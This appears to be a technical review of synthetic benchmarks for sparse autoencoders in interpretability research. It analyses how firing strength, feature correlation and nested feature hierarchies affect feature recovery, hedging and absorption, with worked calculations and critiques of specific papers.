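Suppose an encoder estimates a feature's strength by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction. Because of interference, the reading is rarely zero even when the feature is off. In SynthSAEBench, activations have an average length of 28 in 768 dimensions. Along an unrelated random direction, the reading has a standard deviation of about

28/√768 ≈ 1.0.

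A feature that fires at strength 5 stands out from this interference, but one that fires at strength 1 does not.

The encoder needs a threshold above which it treats the feature as active. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one causes misses. The table shows the expected errors in 10,000 samples, assuming the feature fires on 100 of them with an average strength of 5 and the interference is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

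| Threshold | False alarms | Misses, narrow spread (Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5) | Misses, wide spread (uniform from 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | fewer than 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 30 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 | 19 | 40 |

A threshold of 3 works fairly well with the narrow spread, but no threshold does with the wide spread, even though the average strength and the interference are the same. Vompa states that separating active from inactive features perfectly requires the weakest active strength, minus the interference on active features, to exceed the largest reading from an inactive feature. Features cannot reliably meet this requirement if their active strengths can be arbitrarily close to zero.

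A trained encoder can do better than this projection because it can choose a readout direction that avoids some of the interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench. The classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Part of that gap may exist because they tuned a threshold for each classifier but counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

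An L1 penalty causes a further problem. If one feature is active at strength c and its latent has the right direction, the SAE chooses the activation a that minimises

(c − a)² + λa.

The solution is a = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 5 becomes 4.5 (a 10% loss), a strength of 1 becomes 0.5 (a 50% loss), and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. This shrinkage is easy to correct when strengths are nearly constant, because it amounts to a change of scale, but when they vary widely it distorts weak firings much more than strong ones.

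The SAELens guide includes a shrinkage measure, the length of the SAE's output divided by the length of its input. On its own, a value below 1 can mean either that the penalty has shrunk every coefficient or that the SAE has missed some features.

### Widening the spread in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of spread by giving all features the same standard deviation and raising it from 0.5 to 10. They trained each SAE with an L0 of 25. At high standard deviations, explained variance and F1, which measures how well an SAE detects when features fire, fell for every architecture. The matched cosine improved, which means the SAEs learned the features' directions better.

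The researchers suggest that large variations in firing strength make directions more prominent, while weak firings become hard to tell from interference. Variation may also help to separate features. A single latent pointing between two features could reconstruct both perfectly if they always fired together at fixed strengths, but not if their strengths varied independently. The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues also assumes that strengths vary freely.

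Matryoshka SAEs had the best matched cosine at the benchmark's normal settings, but at high standard deviations the plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty overtook every other architecture on this measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they are not sure why.

Cutting the distribution at zero limits the effect of the large standard deviation, which is 10 for a mean of 4 or 5. The strengths that remain above zero have a ratio of standard deviation to mean of about 0.70, between those of the uniform and half-normal distributions in the first table. The L1 SAE therefore does best with a spread close to what other researchers use by default.

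The cut also complicates the comparison, because at a standard deviation of 10 it sets the strength to zero on 31% to 34% of firings. By the paper's definition, a feature still fires on these samples, although it adds nothing to the activation. Even a perfect detector of nonzero strengths would have a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.8, so part of the fall in F1 comes from the scoring. The number of features with a nonzero strength also drops, from about 34 per sample to 23 or fewer. An SAE with an L0 of 25 therefore goes from having too few active latents to roughly enough, which could also affect the matched cosine.

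### How frequency and strength combine in the loss

Suppose an SAE reconstructs everything except feature i. On each sample where that feature fires, the error is cᵢdᵢ, and its squared length is cᵢ² because dᵢ has length one. Over all samples, the missing feature therefore adds an average of

pᵢ × E[cᵢ²] = pᵢ × (mean² + standard deviation²)

to the squared error, where the mean and standard deviation describe its strength when it fires. This product is the feature's pull on the reconstruction loss. Doubling the strength has the same effect as making the feature four times as frequent.

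The rule is approximate because latents with overlapping directions can make up part of the missing contribution, and the SAE's constant offset can supply the feature's average contribution. The offset hardly matters for rare features, but for the most common feature in SynthSAEBench, which fires on 40% of samples at a mean strength of 5, it reduces the added error from about 10 to about 6.

A rare strong feature and a common weak one can have exactly the same pull:

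| | Rare and strong | Common and weak |
|---|---|---|
| Firing probability | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Strength | 10 | 1 |
| Squared error if the SAE omits it | 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 |
| L1 cost of representing it in full | 0.001 × 10 × λ = 0.01λ | 0.1 × 1 × λ = 0.1λ |
| Average number of active latents it needs | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Reconstruction error alone favors neither feature, but sparsity favors the strong one. The weak feature adds ten times as much to an L1 penalty and uses a hundred times as many of the active latents allowed by TopK or BatchTopK. It is also much harder to detect if the interference has a standard deviation of 1. Higher frequency can therefore make up for lower strength in the squared error, but not in training as a whole.

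Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, describe a similar effect in BatchTopK. They call it an "activation lottery", in which rare, strong activations crowd out weaker ones that may be more informative. Their synthetic data include rare features, which fire on 2% of samples with strengths that have a standard deviation of 1, and common features, which fire on 20% with a standard deviation of 0.2. All strengths have a mean of zero, so a feature's pull is its firing rate times its variance. This gives the rare features the advantage, with a pull of 0.02 against 0.008 for the common ones. BatchTopK reached an explained variance of about 0.99 on these data, but Oozeer and colleagues did not report how many features of each kind it recovered, so the experiment does not show whether the lottery harms recovery.

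The rule also shows a mistake in their paper. They rank latents by the square root of the summed squared activations, and they state that a latent firing at 10 on half of the samples would outrank one firing at 100 on 5%. Frequency times squared activation is 50 for the first latent and 500 for the second, so the second would rank higher.

In real SAEs, frequency seems to vary more than strength. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives power-law fits for three TopK SAEs with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. In the middle of the ranking, firing frequency falls with an exponent between 1.00 and 1.20, and mean squared activation with an exponent between 1.03 and 1.27. If latents rank similarly on both measures, most of the difference in mean squared activation comes from frequency. This would support SynthSAEBench's choice to vary firing probabilities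 800-fold and mean strengths only from 5 to 4, although a few outliers like those in Qwen could still matter a lot.

O'Neill and colleagues' basic generator has 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active in each sample. A second version uses a Zipf weighting with exponent 1 to make later features both rarer and weaker. If frequency and strength are each proportional to 1/rank, a feature's pull is proportional to 1/rank³. The sixteenth feature then has 1/4,096 of the first one's pull, compared with 1/16 if only frequency varied.

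When O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true coefficients as training targets, the best encoders' coefficient correlation rose from about 0.6 in the basic version to 0.8 in the Zipf version, but when the methods had to learn both the directions and the coefficients, their correlation scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Unequal frequencies or the weakness of the rare features may have caused this fall, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

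## Features that fire together

Concepts in text are correlated. A token in a recipe is likely to be near words for ingredients and cooking times, and unlikely to be part of a legal contract. If a model's features correspond to concepts, some pairs should fire together more often than they would by chance, and many others less often.

"Correlated features" can also mean features with similar directions, which is a separate choice in a generator. Two features can fire together on every sample and still have perpendicular directions, although a model may learn directions that reflect co-firing. Features can also fire at different rates without their firing being correlated. If one feature fires on 40% of samples and another fires independently on 10%, both fire on 4%, and knowing that one is active does not help predict the other.

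Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the 2022 interim report on an early SAE test, confused correlated frequencies with correlated firing. To make features fire together, the researchers drew one sample from a correlated normal distribution and converted each entry into a probability. They used those probabilities for the whole dataset, switching each feature on or off independently. Because the correlated draw happened only once, it affected how common each feature was, not which features fired together. When a reader asked about this in the comments, the reply agreed that the presence of one feature carried no information about another.

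### Correlated switches from a Gaussian copula

The remedy is to make a new correlated draw for every sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do this in SynthSAEBench with a Gaussian copula, a standard way to link variables without changing how each one behaves alone. It has three steps:

1. Draw a normally distributed number gᵢ for each feature, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and the chosen correlations between features.
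2. Give each feature a threshold that such a number exceeds with probability pᵢ. For a feature that fires on 1% of samples, the threshold is 2.33.
3. Switch the feature on if its number is above its threshold.

Two features with positively correlated numbers tend to pass their thresholds on the same samples, but each still fires with its own probability.

With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, too many to set one by one. The benchmark instead builds each feature's number from a few random numbers that all features share:

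gᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼεⱼ + √δᵢ·ηᵢ

Here ε₁ to ε₂₅ are the shared numbers, redrawn for each sample, and ηᵢ belongs to feature i alone. The count of shared numbers, 25, is called the rank. The generator draws the fixed weights Fᵢⱼ from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, the correlation scale, is 0.1, and δᵢ brings the total variance to 1. The shared numbers work like crude topics, since features with similar weights rise and fall together.

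### How weak the standard setting is

The correlation between the numbers of features i and k is the sum of 25 products FᵢⱼFₖⱼ. Each product averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so their sum has a standard deviation of

√25 × 0.01 = 0.05.

Half of the pairs have a negative correlation. The thresholds weaken the link further. The usual measure of correlation between two on/off variables is the phi coefficient:

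φ = (P(both fire) − pᵢpₖ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pₖ(1 − pₖ))

The table shows what the copula produces for two features with the same firing probability.

| Firing probability of each | Correlation of the underlying numbers | Co-firings per million samples by chance | Co-firings with the correlation | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 100 | 141 | 0.004 |
| 1% | −0.05 | 100 | 69 | −0.003 |
| 0.2% (the benchmark's average) | 0.05 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.001 |
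| 1% | 0.35 | 100 | about 700 | 0.06 |

The correlation in the last row is close to the strongest one would expect among all 134 million pairs. A typical pair of features that each fire 1% of the time fires together only 1.4 times as often as it would by chance. The benchmark's strong dependencies come instead from its trees of parent and child features.

### Co-firing in language models

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured φ between the latents of an SAE trained on layer 20 of GPT-2 large. The average absolute value over about 209 million pairs was about 0.0022, and it was nearly the same for SAEs trained from different random starts. The average latent fired on 0.3% of tokens. For synthetic features that fire this often, the copula's standard setting gives an average of about 0.0011. By this measure, real pairs are about twice as strongly correlated as synthetic ones, but both correlations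 look negligible.

However, the average φ of 0.0022 doesn't show how much correlations vary between pairs. Most pairs may almost never fire together, since two latents that each fire on 0.3% of tokens and never coincide have a φ of only −0.003. A small number of pairs may also be very strongly correlated. If one pair in a thousand had a φ of 0.5, those pairs would add just 0.0005 to the average, yet each latent would have about 20 strongly correlated partners. The copula's standard setting produces no such pairs.

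Some evidence suggests that strong links exist. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* describes clusters of latents in GPT-2 Small that fire together and jointly map out something interpretable, such as the position within a URL. These clusters were especially clear in small SAEs, so co-firing depends partly on dictionary size. It also depends on the training objective. Levinson added a penalty on decoder directions that a second, smaller SAE could easily rebuild, which lowered the average φ by 7.5%. Neither result measures how often the model's own features fire together.

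### Drawing features from groups

A simpler way to make features fire together is to sort them into groups. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) planted 512 features in 256 dimensions and divided them into 12 groups of about 43. They describe a generator that picks one group at random for each sample, then three features within it. Two features from the same group fire together about eight times as often as they would by chance, with a φ of about 0.04, and features from different groups never fire together.

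According to the same paper, each sample has 36 active features, and the TopK SAEs use 36 active latents. Thirty-six is three features from each of the 12 groups. If the generator always activated exactly three features per group, features in the same group would occur together about a third less often than chance, and the groups would be independent of one another. The intended positive correlation would be missing. Under either reading, the grouping also removes most of the intended differences in feature frequency, because the sampling weights fall steadily across all 512 features but only by about a third within one group.

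### Why a narrow SAE mixes features

Correlation matters most when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that such an SAE mixes part of a missing feature into the latents it has. They call this hedging, and a case with two features and one latent is enough to derive it.

Let the features have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ and always fire at strength 1. Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 does. When the latent is silent, the SAE can output only its constant offset q. Squared error is smallest when q equals the average of those samples, which is P(2 | 1 off)·d₂. When the latent fires, the output is q + w, where w is its decoder direction, and the best value is again the average, d₁ + P(2 | 1 on)·d₂. Subtracting the two gives

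w = d₁ + [P(2 | 1 on) − P(2 | 1 off)]·d₂.

The latent therefore absorbs part of feature 2 whenever feature 1 makes feature 2 more or less likely. If the two are independent, the bracket is zero and the offset accounts for feature 2. Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on four versions of this case, with feature 1 firing on a quarter of samples.

| Relation | P(2 given 1 on) | P(2 given 1 off) | Share of feature 2 predicted by the formula | What the trained latent contained |
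|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | feature 1 only; the offset held 0.2 of feature 2 |
| Feature 2 fires only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | some of feature 2, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | a negative amount of feature 2 |

The formula gives the right sign every time. Its value in the second row is slightly low because the formula holds the latent's activation constant. If the encoder also responds to feature 2, the latent fires more strongly when both features are present, and the best share rises to about 0.24. Even without that adjustment, mixing reduces the squared error from about 0.048 to 0.040, so minimizing the reconstruction loss favors a wrong direction.

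A high L1 penalty helps only with ordinary positive correlation. In that case, an encoder that responds to feature 2 makes the latent fire on samples where feature 2 is alone, and these extra firings increase the penalty. If feature 2 never fires alone, or if the mixed-in part is negative, there are no extra firings to penalise. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly under positive and negative correlation, so correlation alone did not prevent recovery.

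Real SAEs show signs of the same effect. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift along the new latents as these take over the missing features. They shifted more along the new latents than along random directions at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more at 4,096 or fewer. For example, the old latent that shifted most along a new latent for style sheet links in web pages was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use. The test cannot measure how wrong the old directions were.

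*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied the correlation between known concepts and found that each SAE latent corresponded to at most one concept, while each concept was spread over many latents. This doesn't rule out hedging, because a latent with a small share of a second feature could still pass as a detector of the first. Steering, or changing a latent to influence the model's behaviour, usually affected many concepts. This happened even when the training data contained the concepts in uniform proportions, so correlated training data cannot be the whole cause.

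### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features together if it is allowed too few active latents per sample. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fires on 40% of samples, so an average of two are active per sample (the true L0 is 2). Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

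A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features perfectly. The researchers then set the L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, so that a bad start could not explain a failure. The SAE still moved away from that solution during training. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0, but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative. In a sweep of correlations from −0.5 to 0.5, the mixing had the same sign as the correlation, increased with its size, and disappeared at zero. Mixing also increased as the L0 fell further below 2, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

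The paper's main theorem does not quite predict this. It considers an SAE without offsets and asks what happens if latent i tilts slightly towards feature j. The loss then changes at the rate

−2·P(A)·E[cᵢcⱼ | A],

where A is the event that latent i fires while feature j is present but its own latent is not selected. Strengths are positive, so this rate is negative whenever A can occur, and tilting towards feature j always helps. Taken literally, the theorem predicts positive mixing for independent features and even for negatively correlated ones, contrary to the experiment.

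The missing offset probably explains the difference. The trained SAEs do have an offset, which can supply the average of whatever the latents miss, as in the two-feature case. Tilting latent i then helps only if it tends to fire when the latents miss more of feature j than usual. It has no such tendency when the features are independent and the SAE uses BatchTopK, because BatchTopK's cut-off hardly depends on what else is in the sample.

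The incentive to mix features can be strong. In a larger model with 50 randomly correlated features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. SAEs that began training at an L0 of 2 did not fully recover when the researchers raised it to 11, but SAEs that began at 20 and came down to 11 did. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, though many latents remained correct.

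The features in these toy models are unusually common and strongly correlated. In the five-feature model, when feature 0 is present, another feature's probability rises by 26 to 40 percentage points, depending on whether the stated correlation of 0.4 applies to the underlying normal numbers or to the switches. For two features that each fire on 1% of samples in SynthSAEBench, the typical change is 0.4 percentage points. Negative mixing is even more limited when features are rare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso worry that a latent for French poetry will contain a negative component of Harry Potter. By the hedging formula, that component can be no larger than the probability that the Harry Potter feature fires when French poetry is absent. If the Harry Potter feature fires on one token in 10,000, the component is at most 0.0001, and only a great many such features would noticeably distort the latent.

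### Turning up the correlation in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlation scale of their benchmark from 0 to 0.25 and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25. The benchmark has 16,384 features and a true L0 of 34, so the SAEs had too few latents and too low an L0, and both causes of mixing were present. Explained variance rose with correlation for every architecture except Matryoshka, where dead latents seem to have interfered. F1 fell slightly, and the matched cosine showed no clear trend. When they held the scale at 0.075 and varied the rank from 1 to 100, the results barely changed. They suggest that superposition and hierarchy overshadow the effect of correlation.

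The correlations are so weak that they would have little effect even with nothing to overshadow them. Take a latent for a feature that fires on 0.2% of samples. At the standard setting, the hedging formula gives it a share of about 0.001 of each omitted feature. The 12,288 omitted features have nearly perpendicular directions, so together they add a component of length

√12,288 × 0.001 ≈ 0.11,

which lowers the latent's cosine similarity with its own feature from 1 to about 0.994. By comparison, a parent feature whose omitted child fires on a fifth of the parent's samples would pick up a share of about 0.2 from that child alone. Hierarchy does overshadow correlation in this benchmark, then, but that follows from the chosen settings and says little about language models.

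The sweep also did not reach correlations as strong as its labels imply. At a scale of 0.25, the shared numbers would account for an impossible 156% of a feature's variance on average. To prevent this, the generator described in the paper shrinks all the weights until every feature has at least 1% of its variance to itself. With 16,384 features and a rank of 25, that limits the scale to about 0.126. The upper half of the sweep therefore repeats nearly the same setting, with typical correlations of about 0.08 instead of the 0.31 that a scale of 0.25 would otherwise give. At 0.08, the estimated cosine similarity is still about 0.98.

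The rank experiment has a similar problem. Raising the rank strengthens the correlations, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it changes only their pattern. By their formula, the typical correlation grows with the square root of the rank, from about 0.006 at rank 1 to 0.056 at rank 100. The experiment therefore varied the strength tenfold, but only among very weak correlations.

Weak links between pairs of features can still add up across a whole sample. When the shared numbers are large, they push many features over their thresholds at once. In a version of the generator without trees, where all 16,384 features fire with probability 0.002, the standard setting raises the standard deviation of the number of active features from about 6 to about 12. This extra variation could affect explained variance, so the rise in the sweep is not clear evidence of mixing.

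A better test would remove the trees and correlate each feature strongly with a few others, with φ around 0.3 or 0.5, while leaving most other pairs nearly independent. The current low-rank design cannot easily do this because its 25 shared numbers spread weak correlations over every pair. Giving each small group of features its own shared number would produce strong correlations within the group without raising the average φ much.

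## Features nested inside broader features

Some concepts contain others. Every text about a golden retriever is about a dog, and every text about a dog is about an animal. If a model has a feature for each of these concepts, the narrower feature should fire only when the broader one does. Such a hierarchy is an extreme form of co-firing, and it leads to an error called feature absorption, in which the latent for a broad feature fails to fire on some of the samples where it should.

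### Planting trees of features

Each of the 128 trees that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant in SynthSAEBench has one root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children, so a tree holds 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. For each sample, the generator first draws all switches and strengths as if there were no trees. It then makes three changes:

1. It turns off every child whose parent is off.
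2. If several children of the same parent are still on, it keeps one at random and turns off the rest. Siblings are therefore mutually exclusive, as "dog" and "bird" would be for a single animal.
3. It multiplies each child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average. A child drawn at 4, under a parent with a strength of 6 and an average of 5, ends up at 4 × 6/5 = 4.8.

The first two changes make children fire less often than intended. To compensate, the generator multiplies the probability of drawing a child by

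(1/p_parent) × (1 + Σ p_sibling/p_parent).

The first factor corrects for the absence of the parent feature, and the second corrects for competition between sibling features. For example, "animal" might be meant to fire on 20% of samples, "dog" on 5% and "cat" on 3%.

| Correction | Dog: drawn | Dog: fires | Cat: drawn | Cat: fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.0% | 3% | 0.6% |
| First factor only | 25% | 4.6% | 15% | 2.6% |
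| Both factors | 28.75% | 5.2% | 18.75% | 3.2% |

The final rates are slightly too high because the second factor assumes that a child always loses to a sibling, when it wins half of the two-way ties.

No correction can work if the children's targets add up to more than the parent's, since only one child can be on at a time. Most parents in the benchmark seem to be in this position. If the generator stretches its Zipf curve linearly between the two limits and fills the trees level by level, the roots contribute an average of 8.2 active features per sample, and the targets for the three levels below are 9.9, 16.0 and 20.6. But no level can have more active features than the level above it. With the features outside the trees, the targets add up to an L0 of about 59, but these limits reduce it to about 34, the L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. Many features in the trees must therefore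 fire less often than the Zipf law prescribes. By the same estimate, when a parent fires, one of its children also fires about 95% of the time.

### How absorption saves an active latent

Let "animal" fire on 25% of samples and "dog" on 5%, always together with "animal". Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. An SAE can represent them in two ways without any reconstruction error:

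| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "animal" alone (20% of samples) | animal latent | animal latent |
| Active on "animal" with "dog" (5%) | both latents | dog latent only |
| Direction of the dog latent | dog | animal + dog |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Recall of the animal latent | 100% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity of the dog latent with "dog" | 1 | 0.71 |

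In the second version, the animal latent's encoder is the animal direction minus the dog direction. On a dog sample, its output is 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent stays off and the dog latent supplies the animal component instead. Someone who looked only at the samples that activated the animal latent would see only animals and could easily miss that none were dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that an L1 penalty favours this outcome. If δ is the share of the parent's direction that the child latent has absorbed, the penalty is proportional to

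p(both)·(2 − δ) + p(parent alone),

which falls steadily until absorption is complete at δ = 1. Their proof lets the decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent. If every decoder direction must have length one, the total activation falls from 0.30 to about 0.27 instead of 0.25, but full absorption is still cheapest. TopK has no such penalty, but it gains an active latent that it can use for another feature.

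### Steady strengths make absorption cheap

A single latent that represents both the parent and child features can fit only one ratio between their strengths, so its reconstruction error is larger when that ratio varies. The table shows the smallest possible error, as a share of the features' squared length, for features with perpendicular directions and equal average strengths.

| Strengths | Error from merging |
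|---|---|
| Mean 4.5, standard deviation 0.5, child scaled by parent | 0.3% |
| The same, without scaling | 0.6% |
| Independent and uniform from 0 to 1 | 12.5% |

Scaling halves the error because the child's strength now follows the parent's, so the ratio between them varies only with the child's own random draw. Scaling therefore favours absorption, but the narrow spread of strengths in SynthSAEBench matters much more. With either of the first two settings, an SAE that is short of active latents can merge a parent and child with almost no added error.

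### Absorption in toy models and language models

Chanin and colleagues added two independent features to the two-feature case, with all four features perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. When all four fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 fired only when feature 0 did, the SAE absorbed the parent exactly as in the example above, but this didn't affect the two added features.

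Varying the parent's strength made absorption partial. When both features had strength 1, the child latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent latent only 0.22. This implies that the child latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent latent added the rest. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the child latent already supplied all of it, so the parent latent switched off. Absorption also does not require a strict hierarchy. When the child fired without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 in the child's presence.

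For language models, the researchers used spelling, where the right answer is known. They trained linear classifiers to recognise the first letter of a token from the activations of Gemma-2-2b, and compared the classifiers with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. No SAE's letter latents matched the classifiers. One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on the token "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the classifier's as the "starts with S" latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

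Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After the researchers removed the classifier's direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including those for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They found more of it in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction.

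The spelling experiment clearly shows that a latent that seems reliable can miss cases, and that another latent carries the missing information. It is weaker evidence that the SAE caused the mixing, because Gemma's own direction for "short" might already include some "starts with S", whereas the toy model's "dog" direction is known to contain no "animal".

### When the data do not favour the planted features

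Merging features is a mistake only if the planted description is the right one, and the data do not always show which description is right. Suppose each sample has one of two colours and one of two shapes, at equal strengths. A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape has four latents and needs two active per sample. A dictionary of pairs, such as "red circle", also has four latents but needs only one active per sample. An SAE that learns the pairs has therefore found a sparser description than the one the experimenter planted. The two dictionaries are the same size only in such small cases. For example, five colours and three shapes need eight latents separately but 15 as pairs.

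Independent strengths do not always help an SAE learn colours and shapes as separate features. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the two colours point in opposite directions along the horizontal axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the vertical axis, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The samples then fill a square. Latents along the axes have an average total activation of 1.00, while latents along the diagonals, which represent colour-shape pairs, have an average of 0.94. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the pairs, and SAEs trained on such data tend to learn them.

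This is arguably not a failure, because the SAE receives only the square, and a generator with diagonal features and suitably dependent strengths could have produced the same samples. A method that assumed independent strengths could tell the two generators apart, but the SAE's loss includes no such assumption. Samples with only a colour or only a shape would also help. Once they make up about 22% of the data, the L1 penalty favours the planted directions, although training may still fail to find them.

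Peng and colleagues give conditions under which the planted description is unique. If every possible set of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely, no other dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer directions would sometimes need at least twice as many active at once. The colour example breaks the first condition because two colours never occur together. Any generator with mutually exclusive siblings, including SynthSAEBench, breaks it too, so the theorem does not guarantee that the planted features are the sparsest description of the benchmark's data.

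### Do the trees favour Matryoshka SAEs?

Matryoshka training discourages absorption because the early latents must reconstruct each activation without the later ones. If the animal latent comes early and the dog latent late, the early latents cannot reconstruct any of the animal direction on dog samples when the animal latent is off. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the design for language-model SAEs, tested it on a small tree of planted features. The Matryoshka latents matched these features, whereas an ordinary SAE's child latents also pointed partly in their parents' directions.

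Matryoshka SAEs also recover features best in SynthSAEBench's standard setting, but the trees in that setting may give them an advantage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below each root. Each tree had 127 features, and 16,256 of the 16,384 features belonged to a tree. Matryoshka still had the best matched cosine and F1, and Matching Pursuit still had the best reconstruction. The ranking therefore does not depend on one particular tree shape. However, none of the paper's ablations removes the trees, so it doesn't test whether the ranking would hold without them.

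The Matryoshka SAEs seem closely matched to the synthetic data. They reconstruct from their first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the top three levels of the standard trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features. The roots are probably also the 128 most common features, so the first group of latents could succeed by learning common features, whether or not they are parents. Removing the trees while keeping each feature's actual firing rate would test whether the first group succeeds because its features are common or because they are parents.

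The generator used by Korznikov and colleagues has no hierarchy, and on its data Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly as BatchTopK SAEs. This would be expected if Matryoshka's advantage came from the benchmark's feature trees, but nearly every method failed on those data, so a moderate advantage might not have shown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that Matryoshka SAEs also combine good latents with poor reconstruction on real language models, where no hierarchy was deliberately built in. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be only an artifact of the benchmark's generator, although the benchmark may exaggerate its size.

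Not every planted hierarchy favours Matryoshka SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduced Matching Pursuit SAEs, extended the Matryoshka researchers' code for its synthetic tests. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), Matching Pursuit learned the structure of a toy hierarchy with correlations within and between levels, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka could not fully reconstruct the data. The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement, since Matching Pursuit also reconstructs best in SynthSAEBench but recovers the planted features poorly.

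Matryoshka training can also cause hedging, because the first few latents act as a very narrow SAE. In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues started a Matryoshka SAE at the correct solution for one parent and three children, with a first group of just one latent, and training moved it away from that solution. If each child fires on 15% of the parent's samples, the hedging formula gives 0.15 of each child in this latent, considered alone. The later groups counteract this, so the final mixture depends on each group's weight in the loss.

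### When larger dictionaries recover both parent and child

Peng and colleagues argue that absorption is a stage that large enough dictionaries leave behind. They extend their theorem about common features to families of one parent and two children. Whenever the parent fires, exactly one child fires with it, and each child gets at least a minimum share of these firings. If a dictionary has m latents and nearly the lowest possible loss, the theorem guarantees recovery of all three members of family i whenever

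p_i ≥ C·T(m/3),

where p_i is the parent's firing probability and T(m/3) is the combined firing probability of all parents beyond the m/3 most common, with m/3 rounded down.

Recovery here means that some latent fires on almost the same samples as each feature. The directions may differ, because for a parent with strength a and a child with strength b,

a·d₁ + b·d₂ = (a + λb)·d₁ + b·(d₂ − λd₁).

Any positive λ gives a different child direction without changing when either latent fires. Absorption is the case λ = −1, where the parent latent's activation becomes a − b and vanishes if the two strengths are equal. The theorem's assumption that strengths vary freely between 0 and 1 rules this out, because the child is then sometimes stronger than the parent, which would make the parent latent's activation negative, and activations cannot be negative. The guarantee therefore does not cover features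 whose strengths keep a steady ratio, where absorption reduces the number of active latents.

The simulations have similarly favourable settings. Peng and colleagues planted 1,024 families in 512 dimensions. Each sample had four active families, and so eight active features, with strengths drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Under these settings, merging a parent and child loses 12.5% of their squared length, about 40 times as much as in SynthSAEBench. With a frequency exponent of 1.6 and eight active latents, between 92% and 99% of a smaller SAE's latents had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger SAE. This measures agreement between SAEs, not with the planted features, but such high agreement would be hard to explain if larger SAEs kept splitting the same features in new ways. Agreement fell sharply when the SAEs had far too few active latents.

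On real text embeddings, the researchers looked for latents that matched known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category they chose the best latent and threshold on one part of the data and tested them on the rest. Average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for every level of all three hierarchies. (For cities, they had to embed questions such as which continent a city is in, because no SAE could reliably detect the continent from the name alone.)

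The parent feature for words beginning with "a" disappears and returns in SAEs trained on Gemini embeddings. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" fired.

| Latents in the SAE | Active at once | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
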